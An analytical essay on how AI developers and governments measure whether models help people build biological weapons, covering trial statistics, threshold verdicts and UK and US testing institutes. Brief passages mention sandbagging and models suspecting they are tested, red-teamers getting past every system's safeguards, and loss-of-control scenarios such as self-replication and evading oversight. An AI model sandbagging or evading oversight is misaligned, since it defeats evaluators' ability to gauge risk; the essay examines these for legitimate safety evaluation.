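In the planning trial for Opus 4, outside graders gave participants an average mark of 25 per cent without the model and 63 per cent with it. The ratio between these marks, an uplift of 2.53, was just under Anthropic's limit of 2.8 for acceptable risk. The trial had only eight to ten people in each group, so it was unlikely to produce a clear result.

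Suppose again that the 13-point margin on each average is the standard deviation of individual scores, and that each group had nine people. The uncertainty in a ratio is easiest to work out on a logarithmic scale:

standard error ≈ √[(13 ÷ 25)² + (13 ÷ 63)²] ÷ √9 ≈ 0.19.

With groups this small, a 95 per cent range extends about 2.1 standard errors in each direction. On the ordinary scale, the range runs from the measured uplift divided by about 1.5 to the measured uplift multiplied by about 1.5.

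The whole range would have fallen below 2.8 only if the measured uplift had been about 1.8 or less. If the true uplift had been 2.0, well below the limit, the trial would have had only about a one in three chance of showing that the model was under it. The trial could also hardly have shown that the model exceeded the limit. Even if everyone with Opus 4 had scored 100 per cent, an uplift of 4, the range would still have reached down to about 2.8.

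The trial could realistically either rule out the danger or fail to rule it out, and the second outcome was likely even for a fairly harmless model. Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards unless the company could rule out the danger, so the policy and the size of the trial had already determined much of the decision.

A larger trial would have helped, but the number of people needed grows quickly as the true uplift approaches the limit, which is where a company most needs the answer. With 25 people in each group, Anthropic could have cleared a model with a true uplift of 2.0 about four times in five. For the same chance at a true uplift of 2.5, it would have needed about 190 people in each group.

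In February 2026, Anthropic explained that its thresholds had proved ambiguous and added that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action by the rest of the industry. A company that can't rule out a danger can justify its own filters as a precaution, but it will struggle to persuade a competitor or a legislator who doubts that there is any danger.

### Counting fatal mistakes

After Opus 4, Anthropic continued to run trials but had more trouble interpreting them. It tested Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in virology and in creative biology, which concerns new ideas more than known procedures. In virology, graders counted critical errors, which are mistakes bad enough to ruin a plan. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that participants with Opus 4.5 scored higher and made fewer critical errors than those with earlier models, but that the remaining errors still made their plans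 unworkable.

A falling count of fatal mistakes is a treacherous measure of safety. Suppose that plans contain six such mistakes on average and that the mistakes occur independently. The chance that a plan contains none is

e⁻⁶ ≈ 0.0025, or one plan in 400.

Suppose, in an invented example, that plans made with a model's help contain an average of six fatal mistakes. If a better model halves the average to three, the chance that a plan has none rises to 5 per cent, and nearly every plan still fails. If the next model halves it again, to 1.5, more than a fifth of plans have no fatal mistake. Real mistakes tend to cluster in the weaker plans, but the example shows how a company could truthfully report for several releases that plans still fail, and then see a large share of them succeed after an improvement no bigger than the previous one.

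In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model that Anthropic assessed under its rewritten policy. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the model's system card, the new policy puts less emphasis on ruling a threshold in or out and more on judging the overall risk. Anthropic now thought the model had probably crossed CB-1. *CB Threat Models*, a companion summary, explains that the model could give specific, actionable information that saved even experts substantial time, and could combine knowledge from different fields. Anthropic put the risk of catastrophe with the model's safeguards in place at "very low but not negligible".

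This was a stronger claim than the one about Opus 4, but the reason for it was time saved by experts, and CB-1 is about people with basic training. Beginners often can't tell good advice from bad the way experts can, so a week saved by an expert is only indirect evidence about beginners.

### "Significant uplift", but below CB-2

From then on, the harder question was whether a model had crossed the upper threshold. In June, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos 5 that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed CB-2.

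The verdict depends heavily on the May wording of CB-2, which was only a few weeks old at the time. Anthropic's sentence about Mythos 5 comes close to describing the "significant" help in the February version. Mythos 5 might still have fallen short of the February threshold, because of the scale of harm that threshold required, but explaining this would have been much more awkward for Anthropic.

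Anthropic again concluded that Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, had CB-1 capabilities but could not stand in for rare experts. It held this judgement "with some uncertainty" and kept the previous version's biological safeguards. It reached the same conclusion about Opus 5.5 later that month.

When Anthropic was unsure in May 2025 whether Opus 4 had crossed the lower threshold, it acted as though the model had. In September 2026 it was unsure about the upper threshold but declared it uncrossed. Both decisions may well be right, but Anthropic made the more cautious assumption only in the first.

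That same month, outside reviewers examined the published evidence on Mythos 5.1 and agreed that the model probably fell short of CB-2. They were much less satisfied with the basis for that verdict, which was mostly feedback from experts who had worked with the model and found its strategic judgement, ideas and technical guidance inadequate. Fewer than ten experts may have been involved, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic had also introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since May.

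The reviewers suspected that one of the existing tests, a task on designing RNA sequences, had underestimated the model. Human specialists had two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. The reviewers priced the tokens at $50 and a specialist's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the humans had received two to ten times the model's resources.

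Their own prices give a larger gap. Two hours at $150 cost $300 and three hours at $250 cost $750, which is 6 to 15 times the price of the tokens, before counting the processor. Equal spending isn't obviously the right standard, since an attacker cares about the result, not fairness to the specialists. But an attacker would surely pay another $500 for a better design, so a test meant to rule out danger should at least show whether more tokens raise the score.

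The reviewers' most serious objection was that nobody outside Anthropic had checked its conclusion about chemical and biological weapons. The company had given a near-final version of the model to outside testers for other risks, such as its ability to act on its own, but disclosed no such check for these weapons. The reviewers wanted an outside assessor to see the unpublished evidence and publish a conclusion, as SecureBio had done for one of the company's risk reports. I think this is their best recommendation, because reviewers who have only the published card can find gaps in its argument but can't tell whether an expert's notes contradict it.

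Research on the cards has the same limit. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compared the Mythos 5 card with earlier Anthropic cards and with OpenAI's and Google's. It assessed how transparent and verifiable the cards were, but did not test the models.

### The November models

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November together with Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. The blogger thezvi quotes the biological results from the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants had 16 hours to work on a scenario about either rare-earth elements or viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in that time without the model.

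Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Opus 5.5. Since 16 hours is about two working days, using Mythos 5.2 would make the work more than seven times as fast. But no report made with this model or an earlier one had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. According to the card, the model was very good at reviewing literature and running computational analyses, but it overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work and cited papers that were only superficially relevant.

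The 15 days are a guess by graders, and the 27 participants were judging their own abilities. Neither figure comes from a comparison with people who worked without the model, and RAND's exercise had already shown how badly a team can misjudge a model's usefulness. Even a small group working without the model would have shown whether the work described as "impossible" really couldn't be done without it or was just unpleasant.

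If the graders are roughly right, the trial found a large time saving and little sign of expert judgement. Under the May wording, this suggests that the model has not crossed the threshold, though the result is less reassuring about an expert team that lacks only time.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) eight days later, with separate sets of tests for High and Critical. It placed both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, at High in biology. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes several new tests. In one, the model predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments supplied by seven academics. In another, it invents methods for computational biology, which OpenAI grades for originality and accuracy. A third measures how much of a simulated laboratory project with harmless organisms Astra can carry out without human guidance after the start.

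These are sensible subjects for a threshold about novel weapons and autonomous work, but OpenAI says it does not yet have "an indicative threshold" for a concerning result on the laboratory simulation. Until it has one, someone has to judge how concerning a score is.

OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to draw dangerous ideas out of a version of Astra without safeguards, using simple, open-ended questions. They found that the model struggled to combine known concepts into new threats. The opinion of two such people is worth having, but it can't exclude much. If none of *n* independent testers gets a dangerous result, the largest success rate still compatible with that, at 95 per cent confidence, is

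1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The figure is 28 per cent for nine testers and 78 per cent for two. The formula slightly undervalues expert testing, because experts also see how a model fails, and a model that fails hopelessly is more reassuring than one that nearly succeeds. But other testers might ask better questions, and two people are too few to estimate how often that would happen.

SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra independently before its release. It got access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later, and delivered a final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up in biological capability. It also found that an early version, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused one set of dangerous requests. In response, OpenAI supplied an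 updated version that refused all of them.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post on the same release, thezvi noted that scores had fallen slightly on the tests for High and risen slightly on those for Critical. He doubted that the models belonged at Critical but was "not so confident that they don't". One of his worries was sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A related problem is that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that they suspected they were being tested, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Neither report shows that a model held back on a biology test. But the case for "not crossed" now depends on models doing badly at something, so sandbagging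 matters more than it did when the worry was high scores.

News reports tend to omit these qualifications. Notebookcheck explained GPT-6 Astra's High rating in September as meaning that the model cannot yet create a novel deadly virus entirely on its own. But OpenAI's Critical level also covers a model that enables an expert to create one, and a rating below Critical is a judgement based on incomplete evidence, so it does not establish that the model cannot do either.

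### Did the precaution come too early?

Critics of the 2025 decisions can point to Active Site's laboratory trial that summer, in which novices with unfiltered models completed the tasks no more often than novices without AI. They can argue that if the models gave so little help, the filters were protecting against a danger that did not yet exist.

The trial was too small to rule out a doubling, so it doesn't show that the decisions were wrong. By April 2026, Anthropic thought Mythos Preview had probably crossed the same threshold. If that's right, the safeguards for Opus 4 were at most about eleven months early. Anthropic says it has been improving them since it switched them on, and it could hardly have built and tested them in the weeks before Mythos Preview.

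Whether eleven months is too long depends on how much disruption the filters cause. Anthropic says it introduced ASL-3 "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but the filters also disrupt the work of researchers whose requests they block. Help Net Security reports that Fable blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to the less capable Opus 5, though organisations can apply for access to Mythos. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40 per cent fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the protection is just as strong. If it is, and if users made similar requests to both versions, roughly two in five of Fable 5.1's blocks added no protection.

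The benefit can be estimated only with invented numbers. Take the earlier example, in which an uplift of 2.5 would add 1,500 expected deaths a year. If there is a one in ten chance that a model provides that much uplift, and its safeguards would prevent half of the added harm, they save

0.1 × 0.5 × 1,500 = 75 expected deaths a year.

That would justify considerable inconvenience, but not unlimited obstruction of biology, which also saves lives. Reducing false alarms, as Anthropic says it has done, answers this complaint better than waiting for proof of danger.

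Open-weight models weaken the case for precaution in another way. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads its research on AI and biotechnology, says that her team found several such models comparable to the leading ones, and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. A determined attacker could use one of these models, while filters on other models could still obstruct law-abiding biologists. Guerra wants obstacles along the whole route to an attack, including checks on DNA orders, because any single safeguard can fail. She doesn't conclude that filters are useless, but a company that counts the deaths its filters prevent should exclude those that attackers would still cause by using another model.

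### An upper threshold that no model crosses

The opposite complaint is that companies concede a threshold only once doing so demands little of them, and then find every new model just short of the next one. The news site gentic.news argues that the difficulty of measuring CB-2 creates a structural bias towards "not crossed". If a company requires strong evidence to declare the threshold crossed, and its tests can't produce such evidence, it will never make that declaration. Thezvi agrees with the verdict on Mythos 5.2 but asks what higher number would have changed it. He expects a model to overcome the remaining weaknesses one day, and isn't convinced that companies will see this coming with the present method.

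The companies can reasonably reply that critics of the method mostly accept its results. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 agreed with Anthropic, and thezvi agreed about Mythos 5.2. The reasons have also been fairly consistent. From Mythos Preview onwards, experts have reported that the models judge novelty badly and lack strategic sense. Plans that score 3 out of 10 for feasibility also don't suggest that the models can replace a world-leading specialist.

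The verdict does not always determine which safeguards a model gets. Gentic.news notes that Anthropic introduced protective measures for both kinds of weapon with Mythos 5, although it judged that the model had crossed only the lower threshold. A mistaken "not crossed" is less dangerous when the filters are already on, but it still matters because the verdict influences how much access the company gives to vetted users, how urgently it improves its security and what it tells governments.

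But we would see an unbroken run of "not crossed" verdicts whether the models were safely below the threshold or the tests could not detect a crossing, so more of the same verdicts won't tell us which is true. Anthropic could make the verdicts more informative by stating before the next trial what result would count as crossing CB-2, such as a certain number of plans scoring at least 6 for feasibility. Its planned warning levels for CB-2 are a start, though so far they concern computer tasks that it calls insufficient on their own. Guerra says the risk from start to finish is really hard to test, so any number Anthropic chose would be partly arbitrary, but outsiders could at least see when a model had passed it.

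## How governments took up the tests

At first, AI companies alone decided whether to test for biological uplift and who saw the results. The US government claimed a right to see them in October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. The order (Federal Register, 2023) defined a class of powerful general-purpose models partly by how they could help an attacker, for example by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" who want chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

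This wording puts the novice threat model in legal language. "Lowering" implies a comparison, but the order did not specify what to compare a model with or how much counted as "substantially". In *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, asked what framework experts would use to judge the level of biological risk with and without AI tools.

The definition was stricter about safeguards, covering a model even if its developer had added filters. It also covered any model that someone could easily modify to gain the dangerous ability. RAND had tested a chatbot with its refusals in place, but a company could not have used such a test to show that its model fell outside the definition.

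### A duty to report

Biden told the Commerce Department to make developers report how their models did in red-team tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of that department, was to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model made it easier for groups outside government to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. RAND and OpenAI had not yet published their studies, so the government had hardly any standard test it could have required.

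The order used the amount of computing in a model's training to decide who had to report. The interim limit was 10²⁶ operations for most models and 10²³, a thousandth of that, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The lower limit makes sense if specialised design tools can be dangerous at a much smaller size than chatbots. Training computation is easy to count but is a poor measure of how much a model can help a novice, so the limits could only select the models worth testing.

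Biden also gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to assess how AI might help people produce such weapons, and told the Defense Department to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) covers that subject, including the benefits of AI.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The revocation removed the basis for the reporting duty. NIST's guidance on managing misuse was still unfinished in March 2025, when the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security commented on a second draft. Some of the order's concerns, such as screening purchases of synthetic DNA, remained after it was revoked. A November 2026 reading list from Homeland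 Security News Wire includes a *Science* article about new federal rules on ordering synthetic DNA.

In June 2026 Trump signed his own order, which asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to examine advanced models before a wider release. Companies may decline. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government uses a classified process to choose which models qualify, based on their cyber capabilities. A model that was excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking could therefore be left out, although outsiders can't check the threshold. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had finished the framework but kept it confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or disclose who took part, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted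 GPT-6 Astra.

### Britain hires its own testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, runs its own tests on AI models. It does so before and after release, and works closely with defence science agencies, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Many of its staff used to work at AI companies. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to help with a biological weapon, and calls the institute a model for other countries.

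The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of work with more than 30 leading models. The simplest biological and chemical tests are two private sets of over 280 open-ended questions each. In others, models must write protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) or work out why an experiment has failed, sometimes from a photograph.

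| AISI test | Experts' score | Best models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | Up to 60% better than experts |
| Biology troubleshooting | 44% | Almost 90% better than experts |
| Troubleshooting from images | 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | First beat experts in mid-2025 |

The percentages in the last column are relative. A score 60 per cent better than 38 per cent is 38 × 1.6, or about 61 per cent of the marks, and one 90 per cent better than 44 per cent is about 84 per cent. The experts had doctorates or were "equivalent professionals". AISI gives the example of someone with at least four years in biosecurity policy, who may never have had to fix a failed experiment. AISI doesn't report how many such people took part, so it's unclear whether they lowered the experts' average score by much.

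In the protocol test, language models score each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means that at least one essential component is missing. AISI then had a selection of the protocols tested in a laboratory to check the scores. Models first produced workable protocols in late 2024. RAND and OpenAI had relied on experts' opinions of written answers, so the laboratory check is an improvement, but AISI doesn't say how many protocols were tested this way or how many of those worked.

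AISI also tests safeguards, and its staff have found a way past those of every system they have tested. Doing so has become harder. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the safeguards on one system, but more than seven hours on another released six months later. AISI notes that getting a model to answer doesn't show that the answer is accurate or that a novice could use it.

### The novices in the British studies

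The report's most important figure comes from a study in which AISI asked non-experts to write a protocol for recreating a virus, some with leading AI models and some with the internet alone. The odds of writing a workable protocol were 4.7 times higher with AI, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", the same confusion of odds with probability that followed the study by Zhang and colleagues. This time readers can't correct the error, because AISI left out the success rates. The same odds ratio would mean about four times as many successes with AI if 5 per cent of the internet group succeeded, but only 1.6 times as many if half did.

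AISI also left out the number of participants, but the range gives a clue. If it is a 95 per cent range, it is about 3.92 standard errors wide on a logarithmic scale, so

standard error = (ln 7.9 − ln 2.8) ÷ 3.92 ≈ 0.26.

If the study had two equal groups and each person wrote one protocol, an estimate that precise would require at least about 130 people per group, making the study well over twice the size of OpenAI's. If each person wrote several protocols, it could have been much smaller. Either way, the effect is too large and too precisely measured to dismiss as luck, provided the two groups were similar at the start. AISI doesn't describe how it assigned people to the groups.

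AISI's laboratory finding is much vaguer. AISI writes that in its internal studies "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no numbers and no result for people without a model. Some of the novices may not have needed the model, since five people in Active Site's trial finished without one. Keen people may also both ask more questions and work harder, which could explain the link between heavier use and success. AISI said it hoped to publish more of these results.

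The two studies suggest that by 2025 AI helped non-experts write much better protocols. They do not settle whether it also helped them do the lab work, which Active Site's trial had left uncertain.

AISI has since commissioned the same kind of experiment on the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports the randomised trial, in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026.

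### The American centre and its agreements

The US counterpart was also founded in 2023, as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI's main job hardly changed and still includes testing for biological and chemical weapons risks.

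CAISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements with their developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It later renegotiated both, and on 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, and staff from other agencies may take part. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

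NIST gave no results in that announcement and didn't mention biology. The companies have been more specific. In June 2025, OpenAI named both CAISI and AISI among the bodies helping it design and carry out its biological testing (Jackson, *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons*, 2025). Steph Guerra, the RAND researcher who doubts that any single safeguard will be enough, previously worked in government. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), she describes building up the federal capacity for such tests at NIST.

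The US government's human study is the small pilot at Los Alamos, which the laboratory's own research programme partly funded. Its main value now may be its advice for the next study. Romero-Severson and colleagues don't think anyone can repeat a laboratory trial for every new model. They suggest running one or more large trials, perhaps through a consortium, to find exactly where AI helps people, and then building tests of those steps that can be run on a model without human participants. This would give question sets the link to laboratory performance that they now lack, at least until models changed enough that the link had to be checked again.

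They also recommend splitting the work into segments, so that someone who fails the first can still attempt the second. That would show where people get stuck and whether the same people succeed at every stage.

Their advice on numbers is shakier. As a rule of thumb, they suggest dividing 1 by the chance that an attacker would give up after a failure. For a determined attacker with a 1 per cent chance of giving up, that means about 100 people with AI, enough in their view to detect a success that happens about 1 per cent of the time. But the chance of seeing at least one such success among 100 people is

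1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

More than a third of such trials would produce none. A 95 per cent chance of at least one would require about 300 people, plus a comparison group.

### A lab for defence

In October 2026 the British government announced a separate AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab is to receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from companies, according to the official text reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The companies' share is in kind. OpenAI is to provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access to models and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research.

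The lab will be an independent non-profit. It will start by working on earlier detection of biological threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments, so it isn't another place to run uplift trials. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes the lab as part of a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative and adds a second purpose, ensuring that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, but none of the first tasks on the government's list is aimed that directly at preventing weapons.

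AISI received an additional 120 million at the same time, according to *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026). This reprint of a Bloomberg article gives the sums in euros, but it converts the lab's 100 million to $134 million, which fits the exchange rate for pounds.

### What the law requires

None of the three best-known sets of rules for advanced AI requires an uplift trial.

| Rule | Uplift trial | Any test | Published policy |
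|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Not required, but listed as a possible method | Yes, for companies that sign | A summary, where necessary |
| California's SB 53 | Not required | No particular test, but large developers must summarise their own risk assessments | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Not required | No particular test | Yes |

The EU code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories must always assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including the risk that a model lowers the barriers for attackers. They must also test their models with state-of-the-art methods, but they could choose question sets and red-team exercises without running a trial with novices.

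California's law, in force since January 2026, addresses "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing such weapons, a phrase that describes how good the help is rather than how much difference it makes. But the law excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. In effect, the definition uses the internet-only baseline, so a developer can't excuse a new model by arguing that a rival's chatbot already provides the same information. Developers may still choose how to measure the difference. New York amended its act to follow California's closely.

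### Secrets and power

Governments can use classified evidence about attackers that companies mostly lack. An evaluator with this evidence could test whether a model helps with the step at which real programmes failed, while a company has to guess which step that was. The result would probably be secret too, so the public would learn little from such a test.

A government institute also has no product to launch, and its scores are easier to compare than those in company reports because it can give every company's model the same test. But AISI removed the names of models and developers from its report, so a legislator can see that some models are much better protected than others but not which ones. It also withheld its methods for the most sensitive tasks, so outsiders who complain that they can't check Anthropic's verdicts can't check AISI's either.

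Independent government testing also has limits. AISI says it may underestimate what models can do, because it often can't retrain them and doesn't always build special tools for them or give them as much computing power as they could use. In America, testers can also face political pressure. Tom's Hardware reports that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, was pushed out as CAISI's director after four days, and that White House officials had been concerned about his ties to Anthropic.

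Neither institute can forbid a release. AISI is not a regulator, and CAISI has no permanent basis in law. But governments have other powers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Neither the US nor the UK government has said publicly what biological test result would lead it to do the same.

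## Why biological risk was adopted so readily

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each tightened the safeguards on their models under their own safety frameworks for the first time, because of biological risk. No one had yet shown that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Other risks in the same frameworks are better documented, and some could do as much damage, so danger alone doesn't explain why biology came first.

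### How far ahead is biology?

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers the policies of 12 companies as they stood in December 2025. Some policies only name a risk, while others describe a level of capability at which the company has to act. The passages that METR quotes give these counts:

| Risk | Policies that name it | Policies that set a threshold |
|---|---|---|
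| Biological weapons | 11 | 9 |
| Cyberattack | 11 | 7 |
| Automated AI research | 6 | 6 |
| Loss of control, including self-replication | 4 | 3 |

More policies set thresholds for biology than for cyberattack, but equal numbers name the two risks, and two companies account for the difference in thresholds. xAI had judged its models worse at hacking than a human professional, and relied on the models to refuse hacking requests. Anthropic kept cyberattack on a list of capabilities to investigate, partly because the same skills might be useful for defence. METR used a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced.

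Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct an AI system or shut it down. The three thresholds for it are weaker than the table suggests. Magic, which develops coding models, describes a model that could pay for copies of itself through cybercrime, but both Magic and Google DeepMind call their capability levels illustrative. xAI requires only that a model lie less than half the time on a test that pressures it to lie.

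OpenAI has since rated a model higher for cyberattack than for biology. It first treated a model as High for cyberattack in February 2026, seven months after doing so for biology. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical for cyberattack, the first model it had put at that level, while the model's biology rating stayed at High.

OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, the approach it had taken to biology in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). But further tests settled the question within a month, when Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. Testers can let a model attack a computer they own, but nobody can let one make a biological weapon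 to see whether it works.

So biology's lead was mostly a matter of timing, though its lead over loss of control is still large. OpenAI's published criteria might explain both. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a risk most closely if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools of 2021) and either immediate or impossible to undo. But OpenAI wrote these criteria 16 months after the first version of the framework, which already covered biology. They may describe what its staff had in mind in 2023, or justify a choice the company had already made.

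### A rare attacker and a familiar harm

Most people can picture a terrorist with a deadly disease, which may have made the threat easy to accept. But they can picture a hacker just as easily, and hackers are far more common. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown's CSET, told Transformer that cyberattacks provide a huge sample of successes and failures, while there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. The terrorism database that RAND cited lists 36, which is still very few. The deadliest biological attack in modern US history killed five people, in 2001, even though American universities award nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year.

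The harm is familiar, because natural epidemics have killed millions of people. Companies could therefore imagine the result of an attack much more clearly than they could estimate its likelihood.

Comparing biological with chemical weapons helps to show whether AI developers adopted biological risk for its familiarity or its severity. Aum Shinrikyo killed people with a nerve agent but failed with biological weapons, so a chemical attack is the better-documented threat. The chemical weapons treaty also has inspectors, which the biological one lacks. OpenAI nevertheless gives priority to biological tests because, it says, biological threats could be more severe. It uses the results to rate its whole biological and chemical category. Google DeepMind (2025) also says that it designed its framework to address risks in proportion to their severity.

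Severity probably mattered more than familiarity, but it can't fully explain why biological risk was adopted so readily. A nuclear explosion is both familiar and severe, and OpenAI has no capability threshold for it. Losing control of a very capable AI system could be worse than a nuclear explosion or a biological attack.

### What evaluators have to work with

Internet access was the obvious baseline for measuring biological uplift, but loss of control has no useful baseline. Without an AI system there is nothing to lose control of, so the baseline is zero and a ratio to it is meaningless. Google DeepMind's illustrative levels for loss of control instead describe an ability, such as enough stealth to get around basic oversight.

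That comparison suggests that a baseline helps, but the case of cyberattack suggests otherwise. OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking describes what a model can do without a person guiding it, with no reference to what anyone could do with a search engine. OpenAI has also applied this threshold with more direct evidence than any other. Evaluators can do without a baseline when the model does the work itself, but they need one when the danger is a person using a chatbot.

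Only insiders can observe the baseline for automated AI research. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a good mid-career engineer as an assistant would, compared with how they worked in 2024. Six companies still set a threshold for this risk, so they evidently didn't need a baseline that outsiders could check.

Experts can also divide the pathway to a biological weapon into stages and grade them. xAI's experience is some evidence that this mattered. The company said it had identified critical steps for chemical and biological weapons where it could block a user, but was still looking for similar steps in cyberattacks. SecureBio had helped it write the biology and chemistry questions for its threshold.

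Nuclear weapons also have a pathway with stages, but the people who know it best can't discuss it publicly. OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new AI laws, that much of the necessary expertise is classified and that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". Anthropic dropped nuclear weapons from its thresholds in February 2026.

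However, secrecy may not be the deciding factor, because OpenAI also cites the difficulty of getting fissile material and specialised equipment. *Propaganda or Science* made the same argument about biology, that knowledge adds little when materials are the obstacle. OpenAI accepts this argument for nuclear weapons but not for biological ones. The distinction is defensible, since governments can guard enriched uranium much more tightly than the ordinary supplies of a biology laboratory. But secrecy and restricted materials could each explain how OpenAI treats nuclear weapons, and nothing in the nuclear case shows which mattered.

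Biology also has secrets, but enough of it is public for outside scientists to write and mark a test. Transformer quotes a system card in which Anthropic wrote that it had a limited understanding of the attackers, partly because of restrictions on information.

### Persuasion was easy to measure

Ease of measurement does not explain why companies adopted biological risk so readily, since persuasion is easier to measure and they were less keen to adopt it. Researchers can randomly assign people to talk to a chatbot or read a leaflet, and ask their opinions before and after. They need no laboratory or dangerous material, and can have results within days.

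OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. It said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would deal with the risk in other ways, such as restricting political campaigning and investigating misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were split over the revision as a whole, with several praising its clearer risk categories and others voicing concern.

Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later, adding a threshold for models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours" in high-stakes settings, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. The April 2026 version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* still has a section on harmful manipulation.

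Both companies could have run the same trials, so their disagreement must have been about something else. OpenAI argues in its governance framework that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing before release. Persuasion also fits poorly with OpenAI's requirement that a harm be immediate or irreversible, because the harm from a misleading argument, unlike an epidemic, can sometimes be undone by rebutting it.

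A persuasion trial measures changes of opinion, and nobody knows how many people would have to change their minds to cause a disaster. In biology, there is a similar gap between a test score and an attack, but experts can at least list the physical steps in between.

OpenAI still had to return to harmful manipulation, because the EU code of practice requires companies that sign it to consider that risk. OpenAI includes it in its governance framework, which is also its public summary under the code, but calls its approach to it "exploratory". A rule can make a company list a risk even when the company thinks pre-release tests are the wrong way to deal with it, but it can't make the company set a firm threshold.

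### Who bears the cost of safeguards

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had proved feasible, and noted that other companies had introduced similar filters. One reason may be that few customers ask about dangerous biology. In a hypothetical case, advanced biology makes up 1 per cent of all requests and programming makes up 30 per cent. If a filter wrongly blocks a tenth of the requests in its field, a biology filter wrongly blocks one in every 1,000 requests overall, and a programming filter wrongly blocks 30. A company might therefore hesitate longer to filter requests about hacking.

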